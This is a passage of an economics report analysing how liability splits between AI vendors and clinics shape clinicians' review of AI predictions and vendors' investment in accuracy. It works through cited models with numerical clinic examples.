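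The paper proposes making errors more common on purpose. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small random fraction of tasks whose right answer the employer already knows, and pays the worker a bonus for each one they correct. In the simplest example, the worker's effort then depends on the bonus and on how often the employer plants errors, and no longer on the AI's accuracy. A clinic could try this with false "safe" predictions, provided someone stepped in before the treatment. It would work only for checking predictions, since nobody has a known right answer for whether a treatment is worthwhile for a particular patient.

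### When time has other uses

Besides liability and bonuses, limited time can also reduce review effort as AI improves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with a fixed number of hours who gets one unit of reward for each successful project. She sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and she chooses how long to spend reviewing and correcting the output. More review makes that project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. As the AI improves, she reviews each project less and completes more of them. If she judges the AI correctly, her total reward never falls.

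In this model, k is the value of the other work the operator could do in the time a review takes. A better AI makes each working hour more productive, so k may rise with accuracy even when the review takes no longer.

A worker who overestimates the AI can complete fewer projects than she would without it. Suppose a project takes nine hours to set up and an hour of review corrects 63% of the AI's failures. With 1,000 hours and no AI, Qi and Wang's equations give about 80 successful projects. With an AI that succeeds 70% of the time, a worker who knows this reviews each project for about 1.2 hours and completes 89 successfully. If she believes the AI succeeds 90% of the time, she doesn't review at all and completes 78. Qi and Wang prove that once the overestimate is large enough, there is always a range in which a more capable AI produces worse results. A worker who underestimates the AI also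 does worse than she could, but a more capable AI never makes her results worse.

In all these models, every favourable prediction is equally likely to be wrong. The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know when to look closely. Suppose the 99% accurate tool makes all its mistakes in one tenth of its favourable predictions and flags that tenth. Its accuracy among the flagged cases is then 90%. Under the fixed rule, the clinician needs a liability share of 0.175 to do a €100 review of a flagged case, compared with 0.625 if the errors could be anywhere.

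## Can reputation make an operator review when the vendor pays?

A clinic that injures a patient may lose future patients even if the vendor pays all the damages. Obidzinski and Oytana's 2022 model omits this reputational loss, d, and they prove in Lemma 1 that the operator never reviews under vendor liability. De Chiara, Manna and Singh include the loss in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2026) and find that an operator with enough reputation at stake may review even though she pays no damages.

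Their d also covers how much the operator cares about the person she might harm. In slides for an April 2026 conference, De Chiara and colleagues call the loss non-transferable, meaning the operator bears it no matter who pays the damages.

In the 2022 formula for the cut-off, d would add to the operator's share of the damages. If an injury in the running case costs the clinic €20,000 in reputation, the cut-off under vendor liability is €75, the same as if the clinic paid half of the €40,000 harm and lost no reputation. But review in that formula means judging whether a treatment is worthwhile, whereas De Chiara and colleagues study an operator who checks the AI.

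### Checking for hallucinations

Their model is about generative AI, which sometimes hallucinates, producing false output that seems confident and plausible. With probability ρ the tool is reliable and its prediction is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its prediction is no better than a coin toss. Its accuracy is therefore φ = (1 + ρ)/2, since half of its hallucinations are right by luck. For example, a tool with ρ = 0.8 is right 90% of the time.

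Before any prediction, the probability that treatment would injure the patient is b. Treating earns the clinic V whether or not it injures the patient. An injury causes harm H. The clinic pays a fraction α of that harm and also loses d. A review costs k, exposes a hallucination with probability m, and never raises a false alarm.

Exposing a hallucination shows only that the prediction is worthless, not that the treatment is dangerous, so the risk goes back to b. The review is therefore less informative than the blood test considered earlier, which revealed the danger itself.

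For one of their figures, De Chiara and colleagues use V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, b = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. If one unit is €1,000, a treatment earns €4,000, an injury does €20,000 of harm and costs the clinic €4,000 in reputation, and a review costs €200. Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and 1,000 patients come to the clinic. The tool makes 660 favourable predictions:

| Favourable predictions | Treatment would be safe | Treatment would injure |
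|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 560 | 0 |
| Hallucinated | 70 | 30 |

If the clinic treats all 660 patients without review, it injures 30 of them. Reviewing every prediction exposes 80 of the 100 hallucinations, so the clinic refuses those 80 treatments. This prevents 24 injuries, and the clinic injures six patients.

Refusing 80 treatments costs the clinic €320,000 in lost earnings. Under operator liability, each injury would have cost it €24,000 in damages and reputation, so avoiding 24 injuries saves €576,000. The clinic gains €256,000 before review costs, or about €388 for each of the 660 reviews, well above the €200 that each review costs.

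Under vendor liability, each injury costs the clinic only €4,000, so avoiding 24 injuries saves €96,000, much less than the lost earnings. The clinic would rather treat a patient even when it knows the prediction is a hallucination, so it has no reason to look for hallucinations.

The general condition for reviewing instead of treating without review is

k ≤ m(1 − ρ)[b(αH + d) − V] / [1 + ρ(1 − 2b)]

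The fraction (1 − ρ)/[1 + ρ(1 − 2b)] is the share of favourable predictions that are hallucinations, 100 in 660 in the example. Multiplying it by m gives the probability that a review exposes a hallucination. The term in square brackets is what the clinic gains by refusing the treatment after exposing the hallucination.

### How much reputation is enough?

Under vendor liability α is zero, and the bracket becomes bd − V. The clinic reviews only if bd is larger than V, however little the review costs. With a 30% risk and a €4,000 gain, an injury must do more than about €13,300 of damage to the clinic's reputation before it will review. De Chiara and colleagues call reputational concerns "minor" below this level, where Lemma 1 still holds, and "significant" above it, where the lemma can fail.

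A record of what the review found can discourage an operator with minor concerns about its reputation from reviewing. De Chiara and colleagues assume that the vendor stops being liable if a court can verify that the operator exposed a hallucination and treated anyway. If the clinic in the example exposed one, it would have to give up a treatment worth €2,800 to it on average (€4,000 minus a 30% chance of losing €4,000), so it is better off not reviewing.

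Once the reputational cost d is high enough to matter, it has the same effect as an equal amount of damages. At ρ = 0.8, the clinic will do a €200 review if its share of the damages and its reputational cost together come to at least €18,800 per injury. If the reputational cost is €4,000, the clinic must bear at least 0.74 of the damages before it will review. At €10,000 the required share falls to 0.44, and at €20,000 the clinic reviews even if the vendor pays all the damages.

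Like liability, reputation gives the operator less reason to review as the tool improves. The clinic with €20,000 of reputation at stake would spend up to €242 on a review at ρ = 0.8. If the tool were right 99% of the time, as in the running case, the clinic would spend at most €23. Under vendor liability, it would spend €200 to review that tool only if an injury cost it at least about €71,000 in reputation.

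Whether the clinic reviews also depends on how dangerous the treatment is. With €4,000 of reputation at stake and b below one in six, treatment is worthwhile for society even without a prediction. Exposing a hallucination would not change the decision, so nobody has a reason to review a favourable prediction, whoever pays for the harm. If an injury costs the clinic no more in reputation than a treatment earns, the clinic never reviews under vendor liability, even when the treatment is very dangerous.

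The clinic would need less reputation at stake to act on a more informative review. If the review revealed the danger itself, the clinic would refuse a dangerous treatment under vendor liability whenever d exceeded V, which is €4,000 in the example. The €13,300 threshold is higher because 70% of the treatments the clinic refuses after finding a hallucination would have been safe.

### Too little review and too much

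The condition above compares reviewing with treating without review, but the clinic can also refuse to treat. If the tool hallucinates often, a prediction that passes the check may still be too risky to act on, because the check misses one hallucination in five. The clinic therefore reviews only when ρ is within a certain range. It refuses to treat when ρ is below that range and treats without review when ρ is above it.

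| Reputational cost (d) | Who pays damages | Range of ρ with review | Accuracy (φ) over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | Operator | 0.14 to 0.89 | 57% to 95% |
| €4,000 | Vendor | None | None |
| €20,000 | Operator | 0.25 to 0.96 | 63% to 98% |
| €20,000 | Vendor | 0.10 to 0.83 | 55% to 92% |

With €4,000 of reputation at stake and the vendor liable, the clinic treats without review after every favourable prediction, even if the tool always hallucinates. With €20,000 at stake, vendor liability shifts the range in which the clinic reviews downwards instead of eliminating it. These cases illustrate the main part of the paper's Proposition 1, that vendor liability can cause too much review as well as too little compared with operator liability, which De Chiara and colleagues show is efficient for a given accuracy.

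When the vendor pays the damages, the clinic reviews too little if ρ is between 0.83 and 0.96. At ρ = 0.9, reviewing all the favourable predictions for 1,000 patients would prevent 12 injuries and cost €296,000, of which €136,000 is for the reviews and €160,000 is for refused treatments. A fully liable clinic would review because it would save €480,000 in damages and lost reputation. A clinic that loses only its reputation would save €240,000, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't review.

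When ρ is between 0.10 and 0.25, the clinic reviews too much. At ρ = 0.2, the tool makes 540 favourable predictions per 1,000 patients. Under vendor liability the clinic reviews them all, treats 220 patients and injures 24. It expects to gain €292,000 after paying for the reviews and losing €20,000 of reputation per injury. If it also had to pay the damages, it would lose €188,000, so a fully liable clinic would treat nobody. The extra reviews are therefore a sign of greater risk-taking, because the clinic does them in order to give treatments that a fully liable clinic would not.

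Whether this review is excessive depends on whether the operator's loss of reputation is also a loss to society. De Chiara and colleagues treat d as a loss to both, which makes sense if d is distress, or if a good clinic has to close. But if patients leave one clinic for another that is just as good, the second clinic gains what the first one loses. Society then loses only the €20,000 of harm, and the best range for review is 0.10 to 0.83. The clinic reviews over this same range under vendor liability when it has €20,000 of reputation at stake. Operator liability would then make the same clinic too cautious, because it loses €40,000 from an injury that costs society €20,000.

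De Chiara and colleagues also claim that vendor liability can lead to too little risk-taking, because an operator who cares about her reputation and expects not to review would refuse cases that a fully liable operator would review and often accept. This cannot happen in their model when accuracy is held fixed. If a fully liable operator gains from reviewing and then treating, an operator who does the same without paying damages gains more, so she would not refuse. The conditions in the paper's proof require a review to expose hallucinations with a probability above 1, which is impossible. The model does support the claim that a change in liability can produce both too much and too little review.

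### The clinic and the clinician

So far, this report has treated the clinic and the clinician as a single operator. In practice, the clinic buys the tool, earns the fee and pays any damages, while the clinician reviews the predictions. According to *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, clinicians usually don't have to pay damages themselves because of vicarious liability, which makes employers answer for their employees' negligence. A lawsuit can still harm clinicians professionally and personally.

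The clinician's α is therefore close to zero even when the law makes the clinic pay for all the harm. Moving liability from the vendor to the clinic changes the clinic's incentives, but the clinic still has to change the clinician's. Unless it does, her decision to review depends on her own d and k and on what she gains from treating.

An employee's personal stakes can lead her to review when the clinic would not. Suppose that treating a patient is worth €400 to her, because she wants the patient to get better or because it counts towards a target, and that an injury would cost her €4,000 in distress and career prospects. At ρ = 0.8, she will review if the effort costs her no more than about €97. Under vendor liability, a clinic with the same €4,000 of reputation at stake would spend nothing on review, because it earns €4,000 from each treatment. At a 30% risk, review can be worthwhile only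 if an injury costs the decision-maker more than 3.3 times the gain from treating. An employee on a fixed salary may reach that ratio more easily than her employer does.

Throughput targets, which require her to treat a certain number of patients, can remove this motive. If a bonus raises what she gains per treatment from €400 to €1,200, she no longer has any reason to review. A target also raises k, because half an hour spent on one patient's file is taken from the next patient. For a clinician who is already behind, k also includes the consequences of missing the target.

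The threat of dismissal can encourage or discourage review. If an injury gives her a 10% chance of losing a job worth €50,000 to her, her d rises by €5,000, and she will put up to €279 of effort into a review instead of €97. If the clinic dismisses slow staff, the threat adds to k. The second threat is likely to be stronger, because her employer can see every day how many patients she has treated, while at ρ = 0.8 only one unreviewed favourable prediction in 22 leads to an injury. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, only one in 232 does.

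Professional discipline also falls on the clinician, whoever pays the patient. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* describes the regulation of clinicians as a way to weed out poor practice and finds no comparable mechanism for the companies that develop the software. The effect of discipline on review depends on what triggers it. A €10,000 sanction for every injury adds €10,000 to the clinician's d and, at ρ = 0.8, makes a review worth about €364 more to her. If the regulator imposes the sanction only for injuries that follow a skipped review, a review is worth about €455 more, because reviewing protects her even when she misses the hallucination.

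The two sanctions differ far more if the review is poor. If the review caught only one hallucination in ten, the sanction for every injury would add about €45 to the value of reviewing. The sanction for skipping would still add €455, so the operator would carry out a nearly useless check. Conditional liability, which De Chiara and colleagues also analyse, raises a similar problem for the whole organisation.

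Interviews suggest that clinicians expect to be blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist says that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, the psychiatrist would still be at fault, because doctors are supposed to oversee the machine. A consultant psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* thinks that a clinician who followed harmful AI advice would probably be liable, but does not know whether the hospital or the software company would be.

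Nearly all participants in the Jordanian study agreed that the lack of clear liability rules made clinicians less willing to rely on AI recommendations. This fits the lower end of the review range, where a higher d makes an operator refuse to act on a prediction at all. But the clinicians were describing their expectations in interviews, and they may act differently when they are short of time.

### When the blame falls on the reviewer

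*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a human operator for an accident she had little control over. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that should have kept running, newspapers attributed the accident to human error, and the operators took the blame. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators had to infer it from a tank that gave them false information. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also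 told workers to test valves and document the tests in ways that cut corners to save time and money. In the terms used here, the managers had raised k and lowered m.

Elish found the same pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said Uber would likely not be at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been switched off.

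Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction, and that a months-long inquiry had traced the fault before the accidents became public. Her article is about how people perceive blame, particularly in the United States, and does not cover legal liability. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians may unfairly absorb legal liability for errors they have limited control over.

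A moral crumple zone raises the reviewer's d, but this encourages review only if she can catch errors. In the earlier example, with a €4,000 gain and a €200 review, someone who catches fewer than 5% of hallucinations will never review, however much an injury would cost her. If she fears the blame, she will refuse to treat instead. Even when she catches 80%, a very high d makes her turn away patients, some of whom would have benefited from treatment. With €100,000 at stake under vendor liability, she would refuse every treatment until the tool was right about 75% of the time, compared with 55% when she had €20,000 at stake.

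The blame a person gets from others can also differ from the responsibility that person feels. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. The last situation always ended in a crash. Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The responsibility participants assigned to the AI's developer did not change with the number of available actions either.

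An interface that leaves the clinician only one option may therefore weaken the part of d that comes from conscience, even though patients and the press would blame her as much as before. The experiment had no real consequences, its participants were not experts, and it measured how responsible people felt afterwards, so it cannot show how much less clinicians would check.

Shifting blame to the reviewer also changes what her employer does. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* describes a division of labour in which health services take on more of the governance, training and oversight of the AI they adopt, while clinicians remain accountable for how they interpret and apply its output. The health service therefore has more control over how long a review takes and how good it can be.

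Suppose each injury causes €20,000 of reputational loss. If the clinic bears all of it, the clinic will pay up to €242 for a review at ρ = 0.8, even though the vendor pays the damages. If €16,000 of the loss falls on the clinician, the clinic has only €4,000 at stake and will pay nothing for a review. The clinician has a strong reason to review, but she cannot lengthen her appointments or hire a colleague to share the work. She can do the review in her own time or refuse to treat the patient.

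## Which split of liability serves both accuracy and review?

If review were the only goal, the law could make the clinic pay for all the harm. But the vendor decides how accurate the tool is, and may have little reason to improve it if it never pays damages. Making the clinic pay can still lead to a good tool if the clinic can see how accurate the tool is, judges that accuracy correctly and can afford the damages. If any of these conditions fails, the vendor may have to pay a share.

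The clinic and its clinician again count as one operator here. Reputation matters only where the model by De Chiara and colleagues comes in.

### Worthwhile reviews that the clinic skips

An unbiased clinic that pays for all the harm values a review as society does, so its cut-off is the social benchmark for clinics with a smaller share. In their 2022 paper, Obidzinski and Oytana identify the reviews that such a clinic wrongly skips as those that cost more than its own cut-off but no more than the benchmark. The gap between the two is

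(1 − α)h(1 − φ)(1 − v)

The gap equals the vendor's share of the harm, (1 − α)h, times the probability that a review prevents an injury. For the clinic that bears half the liability and uses a 99% accurate tool, the gap runs from €75 to €175.

The loss to society from skipping reviews depends on where in this gap the cost of a review falls. Suppose a review costs €100 and the tool makes 1,000 favourable predictions. Reviewing them all would cost €100,000 and prevent five injuries that would do €200,000 of harm. The clinic would also lose about €25,000 in earnings from those five patients. Skipping the reviews therefore costs society €75,000. If each review cost €170, the loss would be only €5,000.

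At 99.5% accuracy, a review cost of €100 lies above the gap, so society loses nothing when the clinic skips the review. A regulator who learns that a clinic reviews almost no predictions needs to know the review cost and the error rate before concluding that anything is wrong.

The gap disappears only when the clinic pays for all the harm. If the tool's accuracy were fixed, operator liability would therefore be at least as good as any other split, though not always better. A half-liable clinic would also do every review if each cost €50, and no clinic should do any if each cost €200.

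### How the price rewards accuracy

A vendor can profit from a more accurate tool by charging more for it and, if the vendor is liable for harm, by paying less in damages.

The vendor in Obidzinski and Oytana's 2022 model is a monopolist that charges as much as the clinic will pay. Suppose nobody reviews the predictions in the running case. Half of all predictions are favourable and a treatment earns €5,000 on average, so the tool is worth €2,500 per prediction to the clinic before damages. With a 98% accurate tool, a fully liable clinic expects to pay €400 in damages per prediction, so it will pay the vendor at most €2,100. At 99%, the expected damages fall to €200 and the price rises to €2,300. The vendor therefore earns €200 more per prediction by improving the tool, even though it pays no damages.

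Under vendor liability, the clinic pays €2,500 at either level of accuracy, and the vendor's expected damages fall by €200. If the two share the harm equally, the price rises by €100 and the vendor's expected damages fall by €100. Under every split, the vendor will make the improvement if it costs less than €200 per prediction, which is also what the improvement is worth to society. Obidzinski and Oytana prove that the vendor chooses the best accuracy under any split if the operator is unbiased. Operator liability also leads to the right amount of review, so it serves both accuracy and review.

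This result doesn't depend on monopoly. Obidzinski and Oytana note that if vendors made no profit, the price would be lower but accuracy and review would stay the same. Chopard and Musy (2022), in *Market for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Compensation for Medical Errors*, model two competing vendors whose systems' accuracy physicians can see before they buy. One sells the most accurate system available, and the other sells a less accurate system at a lower price. Neither system's accuracy depends on how vendors and physicians split the compensation, although higher compensation makes the cheaper system more accurate. But a physician in this model either makes her own diagnosis or relies on the system, so the model doesn't cover how the split affects review.

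Review also lowers the value of extra accuracy. If the clinician reviews every favourable prediction, she stops half of the harmful treatments. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% is then worth €112.50 per prediction instead of €200. The best tool for a clinic that reviews is therefore less accurate than the best tool for one that doesn't, so a lawmaker cannot determine the ideal accuracy without considering review.

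Obidzinski and Oytana's 2025 model, in which the user chooses how much effort to make, provides another argument for operator liability. A vendor that pays part of the damages has a reason to hold accuracy down, because a better tool makes the user less careful. On the invented cost schedule used earlier, a half-liable clinician lowers her effort from 67% to 50% when accuracy rises from 98% to 99%. The vendor's expected damages per favourable prediction fall from €267 to €150, but would have fallen to €133 if she had kept her effort at 67%.

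Without bias, making the user fully liable removes this problem, because the vendor pays none of the damages directly and the user reduces effort only as much as they should.

### When the clinic overrates the tool

The price rewards accuracy correctly only if the clinic judges accuracy correctly. Suppose the clinic again believes the tool's accuracy is halfway between its true accuracy and 100%. When true accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, the clinic's estimate rises only from 99% to 99.5%, so the clinic will pay only half as much for the improvement as it would if it judged accuracy correctly.

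The table shows what the vendor gains per prediction by raising accuracy from 98% to 99% when nobody reviews.

| Operator's liability share (α) | Unbiased clinic | Biased clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €200 | €200 |
| 0.5 | €200 | €150 |
| 1 | €200 | €100 |

Under operator liability, a vendor with a biased customer will turn down an improvement that costs €150, although it is worth €200 to society. The vendor can also overcharge, because a fully liable clinic with this bias would pay €2,400 per prediction for a 99% accurate tool worth only €2,300. A vendor whose tool costs €2,350 per prediction to develop could therefore profit from a tool that society would be better off without.

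Vendor liability solves both problems when nobody reviews, because the clinic no longer has to estimate the damages when it decides what to pay. But it also guarantees that nobody reviews. Obidzinski and Oytana show that if a biased operator does review, the vendor chooses too low an accuracy at every split, and the accuracy falls as the operator's share of liability rises. They propose giving the operator the smallest share at which she still reviews and making the vendor pay the rest. At that share, the review cost equals her cut-off, which depends on how accurate she believes the AI is.

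In an invented example, a vendor can supply a 97% accurate tool or, for another €70 per prediction, a 98% accurate one. The clinic has the same bias as before, so it believes the tools are 98.5% and 99% accurate. A review costs €100. The last column shows the value to society per prediction after subtracting the costs of reviews and any upgrade, but not the basic cost of the tool.

| Operator's liability share (α) | Tool supplied | Does the clinic review? | Value to society |
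|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | No | €2,030 |
| 0.625 | 98% | Yes | €2,155 |
| 1 | 97% | Yes | €2,112.50 |

When the clinic pays for all the harm, the upgrade brings the vendor only €56.25, so the vendor doesn't upgrade. When the clinic's share is 0.625, the upgrade brings the vendor €75, which just covers its cost. If the clinic's share were any smaller, the clinic would stop reviewing the 98% accurate tool.

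The vendor in this example has only two tools, so any share between 0.625 and 0.725 gives the same result. If it could choose any accuracy, it would choose a slightly higher one each time the clinic's share fell, and the best share would be the lowest one at which the clinic still reviews. That would leave no margin for error. At a share of 0.625, the clinic would skip every review if a review cost €110 instead of €100. At 0.7, it would review at any cost up to €115, and the vendor would still upgrade. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that every operator has the same, known review cost, so their optimal split needs no such margin.

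Sometimes no split serves both accuracy and review, for example when a review costs €100 and the clinic believes a 99% accurate tool is 99.5% accurate. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that vendor liability is then best, because it at least leads to the right accuracy for a clinic that never reviews. Vendor liability is also best when a split could get the clinic to review, but society would benefit more from a better tool without review. Even when sharing liability is the best available rule, they call it only a second-best solution.

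### Bias can also lead to too much accuracy

The 2022 result assumes that the clinic's belief rises more slowly than the tool's true accuracy. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) also allow the belief to rise faster. For example, a clinic might believe that a 95% accurate tool is 96% accurate and that a 98% accurate one is 99.9% accurate. It would then pay for an improvement of 3.9 percentage points but get only 3, so under operator liability the vendor would spend too much on accuracy.

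Moving some liability to the vendor would then lower accuracy towards the best level. It might also lead to more review, because a less accurate tool gives the clinician more errors to worry about. But her effort depends on her share of liability multiplied by the error rate she expects. If her share falls from 1 to 0.9, she will review more carefully only if the error rate she expects rises by more than a ninth.

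If the clinic's belief about the tool's accuracy rises more slowly than its true accuracy, operator liability leads to too little accuracy, as in the 2022 paper. But the 2025 paper finds that giving the vendor a share of liability may not raise accuracy. Improving the tool would save the vendor damages, but the vendor would also have to pay for more of the injuries that a less careful clinician causes. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore prove only that some vendor liability is better than none under certain conditions. Their earlier result, which treats review as something the operator either does or skips, supports sharing more strongly.

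Correcting the bias might be better than designing a liability split around it, but neither paper models this. Both point out that a monopolist has no reason to tell customers they overrate its product. A vendor with competitors might be willing to correct customers' beliefs about its rivals' products.

### When the clinic cannot see the accuracy

Even an unbiased clinic may not know how much a vendor has invested in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues assume that the clinic knows the technology's baseline accuracy, which any vendor can achieve for free, but cannot observe improvements beyond it. They consider this realistic because vendors often keep their training data and system design secret.

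Under operator liability, the vendor then invests nothing. If the clinic agreed to pay more for an improved tool, the vendor could take the money, skip the improvement and never face a claim. The clinic foresees this, so it pays only for the baseline tool. Under vendor liability, an improvement reduces the damages the vendor pays, even if no customer notices it.

In the example from De Chiara and colleagues, ρ is the probability that the tool is reliable. The clinic again has €4,000 of reputation at stake, and a review costs €200. If the clinic doesn't review, raising ρ by one percentage point saves a fully liable vendor €30 in expected damages per patient. The same improvement is worth €44 to society, because the clinic also gives more safe treatments and loses less reputation. Even a fully liable vendor therefore invests too little in reliability.

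If ρ starts at 0.8, a fully liable vendor would raise it to about 0.89 under the paper's cost function, at a cost of €139 per patient. The results for 1,000 patients are as follows.

| | Operator liability | Vendor liability |
|---|---|---|
| Final ρ | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Favourable predictions reviewed | All | None |
| Patients treated | 580 | 679 |
| Patients injured | 6 | 16 |
| Value to society | €2.04 million | €2.19 million |

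Vendor liability is better here, and De Chiara and colleagues prove that it always is once the baseline technology is good enough. In this example, it becomes better at a baseline ρ of about 0.65, where the tool is right 83% of the time. At a baseline of 0.5, operator liability is better, with a value of €1.12 million compared with €0.99 million under vendor liability. De Chiara and colleagues show that operator liability can be better only if it leads the operator to review. They conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

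But the table also shows ten more injured patients per 1,000 under vendor liability. Its net benefit to society is still higher because the clinic treats 99 more people and saves €132,000 on reviews. This counts the clinic's earnings from treatment as a benefit to society, which is reasonable only if those earnings reflect how much the treatments benefit patients. A lawmaker who cared only about injuries would prefer operator liability at every baseline from 0.65 to 0.89, above which even a fully liable clinic stops reviewing.

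Reputation can remove this conflict. If each injury costs the clinic €20,000 in reputation, the clinic will review under vendor liability as long as ρ is no higher than about 0.83. The vendor then raises ρ from 0.8 to 0.82 and the clinic keeps reviewing, so injuries fall from 6 to 5.4 per 1,000 patients. The improvement is small because the clinic's review already reduces what the vendor pays for injuries. When the clinic catches four out of five hallucinations, raising ρ by another percentage point saves the vendor €6, compared with €30 if the clinic didn't review.

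If the clinic could see how accurate the tool was when buying it, operator liability would again lead to the best investment and the best review, as De Chiara and colleagues confirm. Reliable public tests of accuracy could therefore partly replace vendor liability as an incentive to invest in accuracy, without discouraging review. The tests would have to measure the tool's performance on the clinic's own patients, which may differ from its performance in a general test.

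### Why dividing the damages is not enough

When accuracy is hidden, raising the clinic's share of liability makes it review more but makes the vendor invest less. With ρ at 0.8 and €4,000 of reputation at stake, the clinic has to bear at least 74% of the damages before it will review. The vendor then bears at most 26%, and only for injuries that the review fails to prevent. Raising ρ by another percentage point saves the vendor about €1.56 per patient but is worth about €31 to society, so this split leaves the vendor almost no reason to invest.

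The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if the members of a team divide a joint result among themselves and nobody can observe what each contributed, no division gives every member the full return on their own effort. In the clinic's case, the joint result is the €40,000 cost of an injury. The clinic and the vendor would each have to face the full cost for the clinic to review as much as it should and the vendor to invest as much as it should. They split the cost between them, so they cannot both pay all of it.

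If the clinic can see and correctly judge how accurate the AI is, the vendor can charge more for a more accurate one. The clinic can then pay all the damages without weakening the vendor's incentive to make the AI accurate.

Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider, so that the members' shares no longer have to add up to the whole. The clinic and the vendor could each pay €40,000 for an injury, with half the total going to the patient and half to the state. Obidzinski and Oytana mention a related proposal by the legal economist Steven Shavell (2020) that damages for accidents between autonomous vehicles go to the state.

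Double payment would make the clinic and the vendor together pay €80,000 for an injury that does €40,000 of harm. In the running case without review, a 99% accurate tool would be worth €2,100 per prediction to them instead of €2,300, so they would give up a worthwhile tool that cost €2,200. If the clinic could see the tool's accuracy, the vendor would bear the cost of each injury twice, through its own damages and through a lower price, and would therefore spend too much on accuracy.

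### When the clinic cannot pay

The case for operator liability also depends on whether the operator can afford the damages. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) summarises Hay and Spier's (2005) result for products whose users harm other people. Users who can afford the damages should bear all the liability. They then take the right precautions, and competition leads manufacturers to make the right quantity of a sufficiently safe product. If users cannot afford the damages, manufacturers should pay the shortfall, a rule known as residual manufacturer liability.

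Suppose the clinic in the running case has only €10,000 to lose. Its share of a €40,000 injury is then effectively 0.25, whatever share the law assigns, so it will spend at most €25 on a review instead of €175. The price also no longer rewards the vendor properly for accuracy. If nobody reviews, raising accuracy from 98% to 99% saves the clinic only €50 in expected damages per prediction, so the improvement adds €50 to the price.

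If the vendor has to pay the remaining €30,000, the improvement saves it another €150 in damages, which brings its reward back to the full €200. The patient receives full compensation. But the clinic still has only €10,000 at stake, so it won't spend more than €25 on a review. Residual liability therefore restores the vendor's incentive to build an accurate tool but not the clinic's incentive to review its predictions.

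A vendor can also be unable to pay what it owes. If a start-up with €10,000 is liable for the full €40,000, the same improvement saves it only €50, and the clinic has no financial reason to review because it owes nothing. The 2025 model and the one by De Chiara and colleagues leave out both problems by assuming each side can pay whatever it owes. De Chiara and colleagues add that regulation that applies before any harm occurs might be needed if one side could not pay.

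### When liability changes who buys the system

Obidzinski and Oytana's 2024 paper adds the question of who gets to use the system. It models partly autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars that sometimes need a human to take over. In the model, the more situations the system can handle, the less attentive the user becomes, so each human intervention is more dangerous. Some users are "naive", meaning they don't know that their attention drops.

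In the paper's example, a quarter of users are naive. Without the system, the user always has to act, which costs society a total of 50 per user. If everyone bought the system, a less autonomous version would lower this cost to 41 and a more autonomous one to 39. When users pay for all the harm, the vendor earns most from the less autonomous version. If the vendor were liable, it would earn more from the more autonomous version, provided that it sold to everyone at a low price.

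But the vendor can also raise its price and sell only to users who know their limits, since they will pay more than naive users for a system that spares them liability. Obidzinski and Oytana calculate that a liable vendor would earn 2 by selling the more autonomous system only to these users, compared with 1 by selling it to everyone. Their figures imply that it would earn 5.5 by selling them the less autonomous system at a high price. The cost to society would then be 44.5 per user, higher than the 41 under user liability, because a quarter of users would go without the system.

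This result assumes that users' attention falls automatically as the system improves. In an extension, Obidzinski and Oytana let users make an effort to be more attentive and assume that all users know their limits. Full user liability is then best, for the same reason as in the advisory models. The price already rewards the vendor for accuracy, but only their own liability makes users attentive enough.

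### What a lawmaker would need to know

To set the best split for biased operators, a lawmaker would need to know what a review costs, how often it stops a treatment, how often the tool is wrong and how often clinics believe it is wrong. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) add that the best split depends on whether users' beliefs about accuracy rise faster or more slowly than accuracy itself, and they expect all this to vary with the algorithm and its use. As a tool becomes more accurate, operators must bear a larger share of liability to secure the same review, so a percentage written into a statute could be wrong after the next software update.

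## Do rules based on fault work better than a fixed split?

Under a fixed split, the vendor and the clinic each pay a set share of the damages however careful they are, so they cannot both face the full cost of an injury. A rule based on fault makes payment depend on whether one of them took a particular precaution. The vendor can then face the full cost when it chooses how accurate to make the tool, and the clinic can face it when it decides whether to review the tool's predictions.

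### An accuracy standard for the vendor

Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) study a negligence rule for vendors. If the tool falls below a minimum accuracy set by law, the vendor pays for all the harm; otherwise the clinic does.

The vendor in the earlier example can supply a 97% accurate tool or, for another €70 per prediction, a 98% accurate one. The clinic believes these tools are 98.5% and 99% accurate, and a review costs €100. Under operator liability, the vendor sells the 97% accurate tool.

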